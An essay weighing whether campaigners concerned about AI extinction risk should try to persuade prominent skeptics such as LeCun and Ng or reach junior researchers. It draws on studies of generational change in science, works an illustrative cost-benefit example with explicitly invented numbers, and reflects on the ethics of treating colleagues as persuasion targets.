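Lawmakers listen to the leading skeptics. Ng advised a US Senate forum in 2023, and he and LeCun both opposed SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, though nobody has shown that their opposition caused the veto. Hinton told Ng in 2023 that while researchers disagree in public, other people can pick whichever expert suits them. If that is right, even partial agreement with LeCun would be useful, because politicians would have fewer conflicting expert opinions to choose from.

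A public reply can also help when it doesn't persuade the skeptic. Russell didn't persuade LeCun in 2019, but anyone can read the coffee robot argument alongside LeCun's five answers to it, and Alex Turner used the thread to work out what he thought everyone had missed. But onlookers can also move toward the skeptics. The audience vote at the Munk Debate shifted slightly that way, if it shifted at all.

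The skeptics may also be right on some points. Melanie Mitchell was right to question the story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. LeCun's warning about concentrated power looked more convincing in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models overnight. Worried researchers who talk only to beginners are less likely to hear about their own mistakes, since a first-year student probably won't know what GPT-4 could and couldn't do.

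Finally, established scientists train the next generation. In a 2012 post on his blog, Sandwalk, the biochemist Larry Moran argued that in biology, well-established researchers usually promote a new idea first, evidence gradually persuades their colleagues, and those colleagues teach it to students who never learned the old view. He thought young scientists were often rather conservative, because they were busy establishing themselves and a challenge to accepted ideas could damage their careers. If AI research works the same way, a campaign should try to persuade professors before their students.

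### Reasons to talk to someone else

Committed skeptics seem hard to persuade. Even in the 2023 forecasting study, where the skeptics had agreed to listen and took part under aliases, their median estimate of the risk barely changed. LeCun has had well-informed critics since at least 2019 and hasn't changed his conclusion.

Field's survey suggests that the arguments are new to many other researchers, who therefore haven't already rejected them, though they might still find them unconvincing.

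It is also unclear how many researchers follow the famous skeptics. LeCun's main argument wasn't among the common objections that Field drew from interviews with ordinary researchers. If these researchers have their own reasons for doubt, such as the belief that human-level AI is very far off, LeCun could change his mind without addressing those reasons.

Replying to a skeptic can also spread the skeptic's view. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, faced this problem in April 2023 when he published a transcript of LeCun's Twitter argument with Yudkowsky. He thought LeCun's comparison with corporate law was nonsense and accused him of arguing in bad faith. He said he posted the exchange only because LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and that it documented LeCun's views well enough to make further coverage unproductive. "I commit to not covering him further," he wrote, unless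 LeCun changed his views substantially or his actions became far more important.

This was a sensible way to save time, with sensible exceptions, but someone has to keep reading LeCun to know when an exception applies. Mowshowitz's readers also disputed his account of what LeCun believed, and a writer who misreads someone and then stops covering them is unlikely to discover the mistake.

Two of his readers disagreed about whether further pressure would help. One guessed that LeCun wasn't trying very hard because he considered his opponents beneath him, and expected him to think harder, and perhaps see the danger, if a ban on large models gained political support. The other replied that people who put more effort into an argument usually find cleverer ways to keep believing what they already believe. SB 1047 partly tested this the following year by raising the political stakes. LeCun argued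 about liability and open models in more detail but kept his view of extinction risk. That fits the second reader's guess better, though it is only one case, and LeCun may have just thought he was right.

### Funerals and new arrivals

The idea of giving up on the leaders and waiting for the young is old. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Charles Darwin expected something similar for evolution. Nintil's *age and science* quotes him: "I look with confidence to the future, to young and rising naturalists."

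In 1978 the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, checked whether Darwin was right about this by looking at when British scientists accepted that species evolve, starting from 1859, the year of *On the Origin of Species*. Among the large majority who accepted it by 1869, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones. The few who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. Some writers therefore cite the study as support for Planck and others as a refutation. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes what appears to be this study as following the written opinions of 78 scientists until 1869 and finding that age had no influence, which leaves out the older holdouts. For someone choosing an audience in 1859, the finding about the majority would have been more useful, and it gave no reason to avoid older scientists.

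Geology is a stronger counterexample to Planck's rule. Peter Messeri studied the publications of 96 North American earth scientists during the 1960s, when the field accepted that the continents move. Those who adopted the idea by 1963, while most colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The gap narrowed and then reversed after 1966, as strong evidence came in. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025), Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that the older scientists could risk unorthodox views because their jobs were more secure.

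Messeri's own explanation was that senior people can most safely adopt a new idea while it could harm a career, but young people adopt it faster once it is respectable. AI risk may have become respectable in this sense. Before 2023, a student who worried about extinction risked looking foolish, but by late 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI. If AI risk is now respectable, junior researchers are a better audience than they were when Russell argued with LeCun.

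The best-known support for Planck comes from Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The deaths affected 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they found 31,142 subfields in which the eminent scientist was still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and how often others cited the work. They compared how the number of papers in the two groups changed after each death, which helps separate the effect of the death from the ordinary rise and decline of a research topic.

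After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers a year, 11 of them from collaborators, that means about 9 from collaborators and 97 from everyone else. The increase in papers by everyone else was largest, at about 38%, for important work that ended up among the 1% most cited.

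The new contributors mostly came from other fields, and Azoulay and colleagues stress that they weren't necessarily young. The stars don't seem to have been blocking them, since only three of the 452 sat on government grant panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. Outsiders apparently didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. Their papers generally didn't overturn the star's ideas. The study is good evidence that a dominant scientist can discourage newcomers, but little evidence that students will accept a truth their professors reject.

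Newer research on age is mixed. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports an analysis of 12.5 million scholars in which younger scientists were more likely to write papers that displaced earlier work. James Evans, one of the researchers, said older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas". But *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the analysis measures whom people cite, so it shows only that young and old scientists cite differently. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that scientists who keep moving into unfamiliar areas may stay open to new ideas throughout their careers.

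### Why AI may be different

Age does not predict well which side researchers take in the AI dispute. Hinton was 75 when he left Google to warn about AI, while Ng, who is almost three decades younger, remained unconvinced. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, a 2025 paper on the deep learning revolution, proposes that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age. But no skeptic dominates AI the way a star scientist can dominate a small subfield of biology. LeCun's prestige may discourage some researchers from working on extinction risk, but Hinton and Bengio, who are equally prestigious, encourage them to do so.

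Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. They expect insiders to take over more often where the work requires expensive equipment, and they don't know whether the pattern holds in industry. Leading AI research needs enormous computing power, and much of it is done inside companies. A new generation of academics could be very worried about AI without any say in what those companies build.

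They also counted papers and didn't measure what researchers believed. A rise in AI safety papers after a skeptic retired wouldn't show that anyone had become more worried about extinction, since new funding might have caused it.

The studies of Darwin and plate tectonics measure acceptance of theories that turned out to be right, so they don't show how readily young researchers accept wrong ones. If the skeptics are right about AI, a generation that quickly accepts the extinction argument will have made a mistake. Researchers also can't examine a superintelligence the way geologists could examine the ocean floor. Better evidence might have changed the geologists' minds no matter who had talked to them.

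Waiting for today's students to run the field would also take too long if Hubinger's warning about the next decade is right. Most of Darwin's colleagues accepted evolution within ten years, which was fast, and generational change usually takes longer. If the danger is a century away, as Ng once suggested, there is plenty of time, but much less reason for a campaign.

New people can change a field faster when it is growing, since nobody has to retire. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 30% are worried about extinction. If another 10,000 join and half of them are worried, the share rises to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Sobchuk and Beheim found a similar pattern in 23,162 works of fiction published between 1850 and 1940. New writers arriving changed the topics of books almost twice as much as old writers leaving, and this turnover had a larger effect than writers changing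 their own topics. Novelists don't have to agree on what is true, so this is weak evidence about scientists, but it suggests looking at who enters AI as well as who leaves.

### What 200 hours might buy

In an example with invented figures, a group that wants to spread concern about extinction has 200 hours. It could spend them all on one prominent skeptic, who has a 1% chance of changing his mind and 500 followers who would change theirs if he did. Or it could run seminars that reach 400 people and persuade 3% of them.

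skeptic: 0.01 × 500 = 5 expected converts

seminars: 0.03 × 400 = 12 expected converts

The two options are equally good when the chance of persuading the skeptic is 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%. Above that, addressing him is the better use of the time. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, again with invented ranges.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Expected converts |
|---|---|---|---|
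| Chance of persuading the skeptic | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.5 to 25 from the skeptic |
| Number of followers | 500 | 200 to 2,000 | 2 to 20 from the skeptic |
| Share of followers who change with him | 100% | 10% to 100% | 0.5 to 5 from the skeptic |
| People the seminars reach | 400 | 300 to 500 | 9 to 15 from the seminars |
| Share of them who are persuaded | 3% | 1% to 6% | 4 to 24 from the seminars |

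Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result for that option, so the most uncertain number, the chance of persuading the skeptic, matters most. It varies fiftyfold in the table, which can by itself change which option comes out ahead.

We can't estimate the chance of persuading a leading skeptic precisely from past attempts. None of the five leading skeptics has changed his or her mind about extinction, but we would expect that result 95% of the time if each had a 1% chance of doing so, and 89% of the time if each had a 2.4% chance. It would take about 125 failed attempts to make 2.4% look implausible. That would require 25,000 hours at 200 hours each, and there aren't 125 skeptics as famous as LeCun.

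The group could measure the seminars' success far more easily. About 12 of the 400 people will change their minds if 3% is right, compared with 4 if the true rate is 1% and 24 if it is 6%. The group would need to ask people's views before the seminar and several months later, and compare any changes with those among similar people who attended a seminar on something else. After one round it would have a fair idea of whether to continue, which is an advantage of seminars even if the two options initially look equally good.

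The assumption that followers would change their minds with the skeptic is also questionable. Scientists don't automatically follow even people they admire, and LeCun didn't follow Hinton, his own teacher. If only a tenth of the followers changed their minds, the break-even chance would rise from 2.4% to 24%.

However, the calculation gives no weight to the skeptic's own conversion. If LeCun announced that he now feared extinction, newspapers and governments would notice, as they wouldn't if 12 students did. With a 1% chance of success, the two options are equal if the group values his change of mind as much as that of 700 other people, since 0.01 × (500 + 700) = 12. That isn't absurd for someone senators listen to. But the group would still have a 99% chance of achieving nothing, which matters more to volunteers with one project than to a foundation with fifty.

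The example compares seminars with private persuasion, but the group could also reply to a skeptic in public. Suppose it spends ten hours answering one of LeCun's posts, and the answer persuades one in a thousand of the 5,000 undecided people who read it. That is also five converts, in a twentieth of the time, and LeCun doesn't have to agree. But if the reply also introduces his argument to readers and another five find it convincing, the gain disappears. So a reply makes most sense when the skeptic's claim is already widely known. The group should write it for people who already know the claim, and stop once it has answered the point instead of arguing for another 190 hours.

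### Treating colleagues as targets

There is something unpleasant about calculating how many converts each colleague is worth. A researcher who wants to know whether AI could kill everyone should look for people who might prove them wrong, and LeCun and Ng are better placed to do that than a room of students. The calculation favors the students because they are easier to persuade, perhaps partly because they know less. They would also be easier to persuade of a false claim. The calculation gives the same result whether or not AI is dangerous, so a successful campaign is no evidence that its message is true.

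It could also make honest discussion harder. Ng already suspects that campaigners choose whatever message works, and if he learned that someone had listed him in a table, he would have good reason to doubt the next friendly invitation. The same applies to skeptics who recruit. When LeCun appealed to the "silent majority" of AI scientists, he was trying to mobilize them and gave no argument for his view that they could check.

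The reply is that everyone who teaches or writes chooses an audience, because nobody has time to talk to everybody. Explaining instrumental convergence to people who have never heard of it is not dishonest, but it becomes so if the teacher leaves out Thorstad's objections or relies on students' deference to a famous speaker. The group in the example could guard against this by counting everyone who changed their mind in either direction. If 20 people left the seminars more worried and 15 left less worried, reporting 20 converts would be misleading.

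It could also invite a skeptic to teach half of each seminar. The students would hear the objections from someone who believes them, and the skeptic would have to answer questions from people with no position to defend. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* offers a faint parallel from medical research. It found that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to build on new ideas. Such a seminar might persuade fewer than 12 people, but those it did persuade would have heard the best case against changing their minds.
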